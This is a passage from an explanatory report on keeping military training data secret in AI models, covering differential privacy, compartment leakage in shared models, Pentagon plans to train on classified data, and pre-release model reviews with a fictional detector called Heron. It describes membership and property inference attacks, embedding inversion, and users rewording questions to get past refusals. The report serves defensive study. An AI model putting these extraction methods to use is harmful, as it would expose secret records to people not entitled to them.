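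Even if a ministry deletes sensitive records before training the generator, the remaining data can reveal information about them. Wang and colleagues give the example of a medical dataset with every diabetes patient removed. The age distribution may hardly change, and an attacker can use it to estimate how common diabetes was. Similarly, if a ministry deleted every picture of a secret jammer but kept pictures of the escort vehicles that travel only with it, those pictures could reveal the jammer's presence.

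### A limit on what one record can change

Differential privacy doesn't depend on spotting the sensitive details in advance. It limits how much any one protected unit of data, such as a frame or a patient, can affect the result of training, whatever that unit contains. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, give the standard definition. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one protected unit. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

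P[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · P[ M(D′) ∈ S ] + δ

No result may be much more likely with the unit than without it. A smaller ε makes this limit tighter. δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails, and researchers usually set it well below one divided by the number of units.

Suppose a Russian analyst thinks there is an even chance that a certain recording was in the training data. Leaving δ aside, after studying the model the analyst can be at most 73% sure if ε is 1, 88% sure if it is 2, and 99.97% sure if it is 8. The definition also caps membership inference:

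true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and an ε of 1, no attack can find more than about 0.27% of the training records. The attack on the fine-tuned news model found 98.1%.

The limit holds even against attacks not yet invented and an enemy who has the weights, because nothing anyone does with a finished model can weaken it. It is therefore one of the few protections that still work on a captured drone. But each further model trained on the same data weakens the protection. By the simplest rule, the ε values add up, so twelve monthly versions with an ε of 1 each have a total ε of 12, which raises the bound to about 163,000. More careful calculations give lower totals.

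### Clipping and noise

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It changes the ordinary training loop as follows.

1. The platform draws a random batch of about B records, giving every record the same small chance of selection.
2. It computes the gradient gᵢ of each record separately. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. It *clips* each gradient, which means shortening any that are longer than a set length C:

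   ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖)

4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, divides by B, and moves the weights by that amount:

   θ ← θ − (η / B) · [ Σ ḡᵢ + noise ]

5. A program called a privacy accountant keeps track of ε. As *Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling* (2026) explains, the total for a given δ depends on the noise σ, the batch size, the number of steps and the size of the dataset. The platform stops before ε passes the agreed limit.

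Suppose a model has two weights and the clipping limit C is 1. An ordinary tank has the gradient (0.3, 0.4), whose length of 0.5 is under the limit, so clipping leaves it unchanged. A tank under a one-off camouflage net has the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, so clipping shortens it to (0.6, 0.8). This reduces its effect on the model from ten times that of the ordinary tank to twice, and the noise then helps to hide the remaining effect.

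Clipping reduces the influence of the records from which the model had most to learn. A detector can still learn a new disguise that appears in many records, but it can hardly learn one from a single record. This effect is intended, but it is also the method's main drawback for a force that wants to recognise a weapon after the first sighting.

The noise grows with the number of weights d, because each weight gets its own. The typical length of the noise in one step is σC·√d / B. For a detector with 25 million weights, batches of 5,000 and σ = 1, that equals C, the greatest possible length of the averaged gradient. An adapter with 500,000 weights would receive about a seventh as much noise. Much of the noise cancels out over thousands of steps.

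The platform's own code has to do the clipping and add the noise, since a developer's program could skip either step. Checking that code takes some skill. Mokhtari and colleagues warn that mistakes in privacy proofs are notoriously easy to make, and they mark every result in their public ranking of such methods as unverified until someone has reproduced it and checked the proof.

### What the noise costs

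Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, entirely under differential privacy. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Each training step used about 518,000 sequences to keep the noise down. The table compares VaultGemma's percentage of correct answers with those of two models trained without added noise.

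| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, one billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues found that VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from Gemma 3's newer training recipe. Performance drops most on trivia. This is consistent with clipping, which limits how much the model can learn from any single document and so makes facts that appear in few documents hard to learn. In return, the researchers detected no memorisation by VaultGemma in a test on about a million training samples, but they did detect some in every Gemma model trained without the noise.

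For images, the starting point of training can matter more than ε. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, trained models on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets to detect five conditions. The table gives the average AUC in percent, where guessing scores 50.

| Starting point | No added noise | ε ≤ 9 | ε ≤ 1 |
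|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 63.9 | 52.9 | 52.1 |
| ImageNet, labelled everyday photographs | 84.6 | 72.6 | 66.8 |
| DINOv3, 1.7 billion unlabelled web images | 85.7 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Other chest X-rays, themselves protected by noise | 84.4 | 77.9 | 77.2 |
| Other chest X-rays | 87.1 | 83.0 | 82.1 |

A model that starts from similar pictures has less to learn from the protected ones, so it loses only about 5 points at the strictest setting. A military developer could train first on staged, declassified or public drone footage and use the noise only for combat frames. The advantage was greatest for the smallest dataset, which had 12,000 training pictures, and this is encouraging for a company that receives only a few thousand frames. However, any older combat footage used without noise in the first stage would have no protection.

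Accuracy losses can be smaller when the privacy limit, ε, is set higher, which makes it looser. In *Differential Privacy* (2025), a study of leakage from gradients, an older image model's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 84.4% at an ε of 8, and a newer one's from 97.2% to 96.8% at an ε of 25. According to guidance cited in *Assessing the Impact of Image Dataset Features on Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2024), an ε up to 1 gives strong protection, up to 10 is a realistic compromise, and anything above 10, which includes the newer model's 25, gives a weak formal guarantee or none.

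These tasks are simpler than detection, because the model only assigns labels to a whole picture. *Differentially Private 2D Human Pose Estimation* (2025) tests a task closer to detection, in which models find the joints of a human body in an image. As ε went from 0.2 to 0.8, average precision rose from 40.4 to 43.0 with a clipping length of 0.1, and stayed between 50.6 and 51.6 with a clipping length of 0.01. A ministry that finds the loss of precision too great should therefore adjust the clipping before it loosens the privacy limit.

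Adding noise for privacy visibly degrades what image generators produce. In *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025), a generator trained on three million pictures at an ε of 0.5 produced severely distorted colours. A variant that protected only the fine detail, and treated blurred copies of the pictures as public, made sharp images of bedrooms. On a scale where lower is better, it scored about 42, compared with 26 without privacy and 264 when training used only the blurred copies. For combat footage, this method could hide the markings on a vehicle. But a blurred frame still shows whether the camera was thermal and roughly what the terrain looked like, so sensor coverage would be unprotected.

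### Frame, mission or brigade

An ε means little without the protected unit it applies to. Suppose the platform protects each frame with an ε of 0.1, which sounds very strict. A mission that contributed 200 frames differs from its absence by 200 units, and the limits multiply:

(e^0.1)^200 = e^20 ≈ 485 million

The model could be 485 million times as likely with the mission as without it, so the guarantee gives the mission no useful protection. The allowance δ grows even faster. If it is 10⁻⁷ per frame, the corresponding figure for 200 frames is

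10⁻⁷ · (e^20 − 1) / (e^0.1 − 1) ≈ 460

A probability can't exceed 1, so a limit with 460 added to it rules out nothing. These are worst cases, and the real leak could be far smaller. But frames from one flight come closer to the worst case than unrelated frames do, because their gradients point in similar directions and add up.

The remedy is to protect each mission as a unit. The platform combines the gradients of all the frames from one mission, clips the result once, and then adds the noise. With an ε of 1, the bound for the whole mission is e, or about 2.7.

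The table assumes 5 million frames, 200 frames per mission and 100 missions per brigade.

| Protected unit | Number of units | ε for the unit | ε for a mission | ε for a brigade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Frame, after thinning to 10 per mission | 250,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| Mission | 25,000 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Brigade | 250 | 1 | at most 1 | 1 |

Larger units reduce accuracy because there are fewer of them to average out the noise. If each training step uses 0.1% of the data, a batch contains 5,000 frames but only 25 missions. With the same σ, the noise in the average is then 200 times as large for missions as for frames. Raising ε from 0.1 to 1 cuts the noise to roughly a tenth, which is still about 20 times the noise for frames. Thinning the data doesn't prevent the loss of accuracy, because each remaining frame appears in more batches and the platform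 has to add more noise to keep ε at 0.1.

If the unit of protection were a brigade, the average batch would contain a quarter of a brigade. The platform would have to use nearly all the data at every step, and a useful detector looks unlikely unless it starts from a very good public model. But protecting individual missions doesn't cover habits that run through all of a brigade's missions, such as the hour of its shift change, or a secret weapon filmed on several missions.

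Civilian projects have the same problem. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues protected each X-ray individually, but one of their datasets, CheXpert, averages more than three pictures per patient. If each picture has an ε of 1, a patient with four pictures has an ε of 4. Under VaultGemma's guarantee, repeated sequences are separate units, and its training data could include the same document up to seven times. By simple multiplication, a sequence repeated seven times has an ε of 14, with a bound of about 1.2 million. A ministry should therefore remove duplicates and group related footage before it chooses ε.

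### Why the mix of data survives

Even differential privacy applied to whole missions doesn't hide what share of the footage is thermal. Two datasets of 5 million frames, one 30% thermal and the other 60%, differ in at least 1.5 million frames. If each mission used one kind of camera, that is 7,500 missions at 200 frames per mission. With an ε of 1 per mission, the probability of getting a particular model can differ between the two datasets by a factor of up to e^7,500, which is too large a bound to hide the difference.

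The noise can't blur the share either, because it largely cancels out over many records. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, sketch a proof using the simplest possible "model", a noisy count:

count = P(x₁) + … + P(xₙ) + noise

Here P(x) is 1 if mission x was thermal and 0 if it wasn't. One mission changes the count by at most 1, so for an ε near 1 and a δ of 10⁻⁵, noise with a standard deviation of about 5 is enough to hide any single mission. With 25,000 missions, the expected count is 7,500 if the true share is 30% and 15,000 if it is 60%. Chance variation in which missions enter the data adds a standard deviation of about 77. The two expected counts are therefore nearly 100 standard deviations apart, and the gap grows with the size of the dataset. An observer would learn the share almost exactly while learning almost nothing about any one mission.

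A detector reflects its training data much less directly than a count does, and noise does hinder attacks on it. When Suri and colleagues trained models with an ε of 1.0 and 0.12, the accuracy of property inference fell as ε got smaller. But differential privacy doesn't guarantee this protection. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues cite a network traffic classifier that was differentially private and still revealed whether its training data included traffic from Google. Hiding what share of the training data has a given property requires changing the mix of data, for example by rebalancing it.

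Noise could even make a gap in coverage easier to see. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues note that it affects accuracy more for some groups of patients than for others. If a detector is trained on few thermal pictures of artillery and many daylight ones, clipping and noise may reduce its accuracy more on the thermal pictures, and anyone who tests it would find a wider difference between the two. Before choosing an ε, the ministry should compare the scores for each sensor and target with and without the noise.

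## Keeping compartments apart when units share a model

Noise and delay hide information from everyone, but within an armed force, some users of a model are entitled to a record and others aren't. An Iraq analyst may hold a top-secret clearance but not be authorized to read agents' reports about Chinese weapons. If the Iraq and China desks share a model trained on both sets of reports, the analyst might get the Chinese material just by asking. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German (2026) for *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. Raymond now runs Unstructured, a company that sells part of an alternative, but his commercial interest doesn't change how the material could leak.

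### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was planning secure environments in which companies such as OpenAI and xAI could train models on classified data. Until then, language models on classified networks had used classified documents to answer questions but had not been trained on them.

The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that training would take place on a copy of the company's model, in data centres accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials wanted to try unclassified material first, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed.

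A trial on commercially available images will measure accuracy but not leakage between compartments, because none of the data needs to be kept separate. Officials could test for leakage by dividing the images into mock compartments and planting test records in each.

The official case for using the data is that no rival has anything like them. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, made this case in a January strategy memo signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth. The memo lists operational data from two decades of combat among America's main advantages and states, "Our data advantage is meaningless if our developers and operators cannot exploit it." It lets the department's chief AI office order the release of any data to "cleared users with valid purpose", within security guidelines. Anyone who refuses such a request has seven days to justify it.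 Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that training could make answers more accurate and detailed when a new situation resembles a past one that never became public.

The memo's rule covers the person who receives the data. A model trained on that data may reveal it to every later user, and nobody has checked whether those users have a valid purpose.

Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised this problem when the plan became known. Because the trained versions would be for military use, Mehta worried less about secrets reaching the public than about one model serving departments with different access rights. Mehta's example was an operative's name reaching a part of the department that isn't supposed to have it.

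A shared model could reveal names to the wrong users even if no one tries to extract them. Suppose 100,000 people each ask it 20 questions a day. If one answer in a million contains a name the user shouldn't see, about two names would leak each day.

The steps announced since March concern using models, not training them. In May the Pentagon agreed with eight companies to run their AI on networks for secret and more highly classified data, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). By September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other companies', according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). A version of ChatGPT added to the Pentagon's general AI portal in August handles only unclassified data, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI will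 not train its models on that data. None of this confirms that classified training has begun, though it could start without an announcement.

### Why rules for documents fail on weights

Controlling access to documents requires a label on each one and a list of what each user may see. US rules require authors to mark which portions of a document are classified, so an official can cut out one top-secret paragraph and hand over the rest. Nobody can mark a model's weights this way, because each weight's value depends on many training records.

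A model with a single weight shows the difficulty. The weight starts at 0, and each record moves it halfway towards that record's value. A report from the Iraq desk has the value 4, and one from the China desk has the value 10.

After the Iraq report: 0 + ½ · (4 − 0) = 2

After the China report: 2 + ½ · (10 − 2) = 6

An engineer can't remove the Iraq report's influence by subtracting the 2 that it added to the weight. That would leave 4, but training on the China report alone would have given 5, because the Iraq report also changed how far the China report moved the weight. With billions of weights and millions of records, the only sure way to remove one desk's reports is to retrain the model without them.

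Developers can instead train the model to refuse questions outside the user's compartment. But the information stays in the weights, so a user may still be able to get it by rewording the question.

### How to classify a trained model

The closest official rule is *derivative classification* in Executive Order 13526. Anyone who puts classified information into a new form must carry over the source's markings, and material drawn from several sources keeps the longest period of secrecy among them. Under a strict reading, a model trained on 100,000 reports would be top secret if one of them was.

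Whether training puts information "into a new form" is debatable, because a model may retain nothing recoverable from most of its training records. The order doesn't mention model weights. A security classification guide, which lists the facts about a programme that are secret, could contain a more specific rule, but many of these guides are not public.

The strict reading is simple and cautious, but it lets few people use the model. Suppose 10,000 people hold top-secret clearances and each compartment admits one in five of them at random. A model trained on three compartments would be open to about 80 people, and one trained on five compartments to about three. Real compartments share more members than this, but each one added to the training data still shrinks the group.

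The strict reading can also set the classification level too low. Unclassified reports can become classified when combined (classification by compilation), so a model trained on thousands of them could reveal a secret pattern.

Classifying a model at the same level as its training data doesn't work when the model is carried on a drone. If the footage is secret, the detector trained on it is secret too, and the force sends a secret file across enemy lines every day in a machine it expects to lose. Somebody has to judge how much the finished model reveals, because the classification of its training data doesn't determine that.

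### Four ways to separate the data

A force can avoid part of this problem by never mixing the compartments in one set of weights. The table compares four designs, with ratings estimated from how each design works rather than measured in a common test.

| Design | Leakage between compartments | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per compartment | None through the weights, if every model starts from public data | Poor where a compartment has few records | Highest, with separate training and servers for each |
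| Shared base with one adapter per compartment | Low, if the base never trained on secrets and the right adapter loads | Often close to full training; less predictable with several adapters at once | Small files, but new adapters for every new base |
| Retrieval with a rights check at each query | No secrets in the weights; depends on labels, rights and logs | Good for facts in a report, weak for skills | No training, but constant upkeep of the library |
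| Modular model | None from a module that is absent, if its owner trained it separately | Good in one civilian test | A larger model, with a module to train for each owner |

Training a separate model for each compartment gives the firmest boundary and suits a force with two or three large compartments. It works badly when people are cleared for several. An analyst cleared for Iraq, naval movements and signals intelligence has to query three models in turn, and none of them can link an intercepted call to a ship. A further model trained on all three compartments would make that link, but ten compartments have 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, possible combinations, so the force could train models only for the few combinations that many people need.

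Adapters are much cheaper. A language model stores most of its weights in large grids. One common kind of adapter leaves a grid W unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + B·A

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter contains about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many. At that ratio, ten full copies of a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights need 160 GB, while one copy with ten adapters needs about 17 GB. The server loads whichever adapter matches the user's rights.

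The base model has to stay free of secrets. If a developer improves it by training it on a few thousand classified reports, every user of every adapter gets the retrained model.

An adapter can reveal the make-up of its training data, so it needs the same protection as the reports it was trained on. For a user with access to two compartments, the server could add both adapters to the base model. But the adapters were trained separately, so the force would have to test them together for accuracy and for answers that neither gives alone.

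Modular models, such as FlexOlmo, are meant for such combinations. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, released FlexOlmo in 2025. Each data owner copies a public model and trains one module, called an expert, on its own data without sharing that data. The institute then joins the experts into one model, in which a component called a router selects the experts that process each piece of text. Anyone running the model can leave out an expert without further training. Across 31 tests, adding the owners' experts improved the average score by 41% relative to the public model alone.

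Removing an expert is a stronger guarantee than relying on the model to refuse, because an absent expert can't influence an answer. This guarantee holds only if the owners trained their experts separately, since joint training after the merger would spread traces of each dataset into the other experts. FlexOlmo's router also keeps a list of numbers for each expert that reflects the subject of its training data, so a force should remove that list along with the expert. On a drone, it should delete unused experts from the model file rather than just switch them off, because an enemy who has the file can switch them back on.

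How often the base model changes also affects the choice. Hegseth's memo calls for new commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. A retrieval system can switch to a new model at once because the secrets are stored outside the model. Adapters, modules and separate models must be retrained each time, which could mean a dozen rounds of training a year for every compartment.

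Retrieval is therefore the natural choice for an analyst who needs facts from reports. It helps much less with a detector, which has to recognise a disguised tank within a fraction of a second, perhaps without a radio link. To build one, a force would have to train a model and decide which units' footage to include.

### One query through the retrieval design

German describes an Iraq analyst who asks an assistant how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system first checks who is asking and what that person may see. If the analyst changed desks last week and nobody updated the access list, every later step will use the old access rights, even if it otherwise works correctly.

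The system then turns the question into an embedding and searches a library for passages with similar embeddings. In German's example, the library holds only documents for the analyst's task, so a search about China finds nothing.

A force might prefer one large library with a label on each passage, because it is easier to maintain. It then has to check each analyst's access rights before it searches. If it filters the results afterwards, a search might fetch the ten closest passages and the filter remove seven that the analyst isn't allowed to see. The analyst gets three passages instead of ten, and can guess that other desks hold a lot on the subject.

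The embeddings need as much protection as the reports. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of short texts exactly from their embeddings alone, so a technician with a copy of the index could reconstruct parts of the reports.

Even a perfect access check fails if a document has the wrong label. An Air Force notice in August described high error rates and frequent over-classification in the Pentagon's current process, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). In October Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI tools for classification decisions, to start within six months. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabelling but might also produce mistakes faster. In a retrieval system, one wrong labelling rule applied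 to 50,000 reports would make all of them available to people who shouldn't see them on the same day.

Next, a commercial model on secure servers writes the answer from the permitted passages. The analyst may be entitled to see every passage but not the answer, since eight separate ship sightings, for example, could together reveal the route of a carrier group. The answer is also a new document with no marking. The system can give it the highest marking among the passages used, but that doesn't account for what they reveal together.

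The people who run the model may also be observers. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which cleared OpenAI engineers help the government. Keeping the model in the cloud limits analysts to black-box access. But an engineer who repairs the system for several desks might see questions and passages from all of them, and a clearance alone doesn't give that engineer a need to know.

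Such systems often delete the question and the answer when the session ends. This keeps secrets out of later training, but it also destroys the evidence if someone has repeatedly tried to extract another desk's reports. It is better to keep the log inside the analyst's own compartment and let a security officer cleared for that compartment read it, although the force must then guard the log as one more collection of secrets.

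### The Army's warning about ordinary access control

All four designs rely on a check that connects each user to the right model, adapter, library or module. In September 2025 the US Army found that it could not rely on such a check in an important new system.

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril and Palantir were among the companies building it. In a memo of 5 September about an early prototype, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, wrote, "We cannot control who sees what" (BNN Bloomberg, 2025, carrying a Reuters report). The Army also couldn't see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. The memo warned that the flaws exposed the system to insider threats and "data spillage" (Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity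 deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

In a system like this, a curious colleague can open the file, so no one needs membership inference or a shadow model. Without a record of what users do, the Army might never find out that someone had looked.

Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the service had worked with the developer to mitigate the flaws (Collins, 2025). Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, an automated news summary, adds that Garciga gave a timeframe of days or weeks for most of the repairs, with one application still needing work.

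By August 2026 the platform combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), each application undergoes code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the system, and further scans during use. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it.

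These measures deal with unsafe software and make the system easier to monitor. They wouldn't stop an authorised soldier from opening another unit's files, which was the memo's first complaint. The evidence that the Army has fixed that problem is mainly statements from its officials and contractors. An outside tester could check by logging in as an ordinary user from one unit and trying to open another unit's records.

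Making logins easier also weakens access control. An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, so commanders pushed the vendors to let soldiers log in just once. Axios reports that other security controls continue to run in the background. If those controls can't detect when a tablet changes hands, the next user gets the previous soldier's access, including to any model that soldier could use.

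## Reviewing models before release and limiting queries afterwards

Hospitals and statistics offices let outside researchers study confidential records in *trusted research environments*, where staff must approve everything that leaves. These environments are the closest civilian counterpart to a military training platform, and staff at some of them now review trained models as well as tables and graphs. They check for leaks about individual people, so a ministry that copies their reviews has to add tests for operational patterns.

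### How research environments check what leaves

*Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2021) describes the *Five Safes*, five headings under which most research environments organise their protections. Researchers sign rules of conduct (safe people), and their project has to benefit the public (safe projects). They usually get only the records they need, without names (safe data), and work on them in a closed system (safe settings). Staff then check every result before it leaves (safe outputs). Avengers Labs has counterparts to the first four: vetting, review of proposals, selection of frames for each task and a sealed platform. Its published access terms don't include a release review, which would be the fifth.

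Checkers have simple rules for ordinary results. They reject a table if any cell describes fewer than a set number of people, because a reader might recognise them. A regression fits a formula with a few coefficients, and *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2025) reports that the records typically have to outnumber the coefficients by at least ten. A detector with 25 million weights and 5 million training frames would fail this test, because it has 20 million more weights than frames. Many neural networks that leak very little would also fail, so the rule can't distinguish safe networks from unsafe ones.

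Checkers can't judge a model by reading it either, because the file is a mass of numbers. Some types of model also contain copies of training records, which they need to work. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues add, in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, that there is no agreed standard for acceptable risk. Jefferson's team interviewed 20 research environments, 14 of them British, and found no mature process for checking models.

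Research environments also exist so that researchers can publish the patterns they find. A hospital wants other doctors to know that a scan works poorly on older patients, but a defence ministry may want to hide that its detector works poorly on thermal images.

### What the SACRO-ML tools test

SACRO-ML is a free set of tools for checking models before they leave a research environment. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes its two parts. Before training, it compares the researcher's settings with limits that the staff keep in a file researchers can't edit, and warns about settings that encourage memorisation. After training, it runs simulated attacks, including the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) for membership inference.

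It also runs a "worst-case" attack, which is trained on the model's answers to records whose membership the staff already know. No real attacker has that advantage, but Smith and colleagues included the attack because nobody can control which attacks people will invent after a release. The attack still isn't a true upper limit, because it applies the same rule to every record, while LiRA adjusts for how difficult each record is.

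The Eastern England Secure Data Environment's *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (2026) includes these tools in a working procedure for health data. Reviewers use the results to decide whether to release a model, send it back for changes or refuse it.

The checks before training work fairly well for simple models. Preen and Smith attacked decision trees and related models in about 73,600 combinations of dataset and settings. From one hospital dataset, they derived a few rules, such as avoiding deep trees whose end points each cover few records. On five other datasets, the rules identified whether settings were in the riskiest fifth with 89% to 97% accuracy. Calling every setting low-risk would have been 80% accurate. Avoiding the risky settings usually reduced the model's performance only slightly. In one case, it lowered the attack's AUC by 0.13 and the model's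 own by only 0.005.

Nearly every model that a quick inspection of the finished trees flagged did leak, but some of the models that passed leaked too. At the lowest false-positive rate in the study, only 97 of the results differed clearly from chance, probably because most of the datasets had 5,000 records or fewer.

Shortcuts are less reliable for neural networks. Preen and Smith ran LiRA on 88 small networks in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) and compared the results with measures that need only the weights. One of these measures, roughly a count of how many independent directions a layer uses, tracked the attack's overall success well, with rank correlations of 0.87 for image models and 0.60 for models of tabular data. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a combination of two indicators explained only 19% and 16% of the differences between models. For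 the image models, the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data was almost unrelated to leakage at that rate. Such indicators can help a reviewer decide which models to test first, but they can't replace testing.

None of these studies covered detectors, and SACRO-ML's attacks look for individual records and their attributes, not for the make-up of the training data.

### A review for a military model

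A ministry could adapt the civilian procedure as follows.

1. Name the patterns to protect. An intelligence officer writes down specific facts, such as "thermal cameras rarely film artillery in the southern sector". Reviewers can't test for "anything sensitive".
2. Name the observers and what each will get, whether weights, answers or only the sight of a drone in action. For a model that flies, the list always includes an enemy who captures it.
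3. Set some footage aside before training, in whole missions. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) advise that the developers should never receive this part. Comparison data that testers collect later tend to differ from the training data in ways that distort the result.
4. Fix the tests and pass marks in writing before anyone sees a result. The testers should be independent of the company and of the official who wants the release.
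5. Inspect the file. Saved models often contain leftovers from training, such as the names of data fields, and a file nearly as large as the dataset may contain the dataset.
6. Run membership tests on missions, property tests on each named pattern, and a search for planted test records.
7. Compare the model with every earlier version that may have left the platform.
8. Release the weights, offer queries only, send the model back for retraining, or refuse.

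Some models need only some of these safeguards. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting projects by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. A detector that never leaves a guarded air-defence centre could get a lighter review than one that flies over Russian lines.

### Heron, a fictional detector

Suppose a company has trained a detector called Heron to find artillery and jamming trucks, using footage from 1,000 missions. The company needs the weights because Heron will run on drones without a radio link. The ministry wants to hide that only 5% of its artillery frames are thermal and that it has new footage of one kind of jamming truck. The pass marks and results below are illustrative, and a real ministry would have to set its own marks.

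| Check | Pass mark | First version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training missions flagged, out of 1,000 | at most 6 | 31 | 4 |
| Correct guesses of the thermal share, out of 40 | at most 25 | 37 | 23 |
| Rise in jamming trucks found since the last version, beyond the rise for other vehicles | at most 10 points | 19 points | 18 points |
| Guns found in all test pictures | at least 75% | 84% | 79% |

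For the membership test, the reviewers also use 1,000 missions that they kept out of training, and set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags one of them. If Heron leaked nothing, the attack should flag about one training mission too. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numbers for personal data and finds that the result differs from chance only at seven flags or more. Heron therefore passes if the attack flags no more than six training missions.

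For the property test, the platform uses the company's code to train 40 copies of Heron. Thermal cameras supply 5% of the artillery frames in the training data for half the copies, and 30% for the other half. An attack then guesses which percentage each copy was trained on. Heron passes if the attack gets 25 or fewer copies right, because random guessing would get 26 or more right only 4% of the time.

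The first version fails three of the four checks. The company retrains from a public model, varies the pictures more, and uses the same fixed number of thermal and daylight artillery frames, regardless of how many the archive holds. These changes solve the first two problems but lower accuracy by five points.

The truck result still fails. The update was meant to help Heron find the truck, and the result can't pass unless Heron gets worse at finding it. A named officer accepts this leak, partly because Russian crews will notice the strikes anyway. The ministry releases the retrained weights, while the first version stays on the platform, where the company's engineers can send it queries. If the thermal share had still leaked, the ministry would have had to train the model again, refuse the release or accept the leak. A queries-only release would not have worked, because a drone without a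 link can't send queries.

The file has to record every attempt to pass the test. If an attack's true accuracy is 70%, a test with 40 copies misses it about one time in five. A company that submits five equally leaky versions therefore has about a two-in-three chance that at least one passes.

### Why a pass isn't proof

Heron's four flags don't rule out a leak affecting more than four missions. Brännvall and colleagues calculate that a test of this size reliably detects a leak only if it affects at least about 12 missions in 1,000 and the attack catches all of them. If the attack catches one in ten, the leak has to affect roughly ten times as many missions.

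A reviewer who tests a model with less computing power can miss many training records that an attacker could identify. On one set of images, an attack with 64 shadow models identified 12.9% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 1%. With eight shadow models, one version of the same attack identified 2.7%.

An attack's average success rate can hide how exposed some records are. Brännvall and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attack found 4% of a dataset's records overall but identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. For a ministry, that record might be the only picture of a new weapon. The planted test records should therefore resemble the rarest and most secret frames. If the attack misses even those, its failure to find other records is little evidence that they are safe.

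Deleting the exposed records can expose others. In one experiment, researchers removed the most exposed tenth of the records and retrained the model from scratch. Records that had been safe became exposed because they were now the most unusual ones left. The ministry therefore has to repeat the whole test after any deletion.

Differential privacy sets an upper limit on how much a model leaks, while a successful attack shows only a minimum. The limit matters most for weights, because once they are released the ministry can't recall them when a better attack appears. It holds only if the code is correct, and a test with planted records can expose a mistake. If the ministry trained with an ε of 1 and the test shows that the real value must be at least 3, the code or the calculation is wrong. But a guarantee for each mission wouldn't cover Heron's thermal share, so for that pattern the ministry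 can rely only on its own test.

### Limiting what users can ask

If the ministry keeps the weights on its own server, it can control who queries the model, how many queries they send and what the model returns. Withholding the weights alone hinders membership inference less than one might expect, because the leading attacks use only a model's answers.

Returning labels without confidences reduces leakage somewhat, but the property attack on the smile detector described earlier still worked without them. Membership attacks can also work with labels alone, though they need more queries. An observer can send slightly altered copies of a picture and count how often the label changes to recover some of the information the confidence would have given. Rounding confidences to "low", "medium" and "high" reveals more than a bare label but still lets an operator tell a likely tank from a guess.

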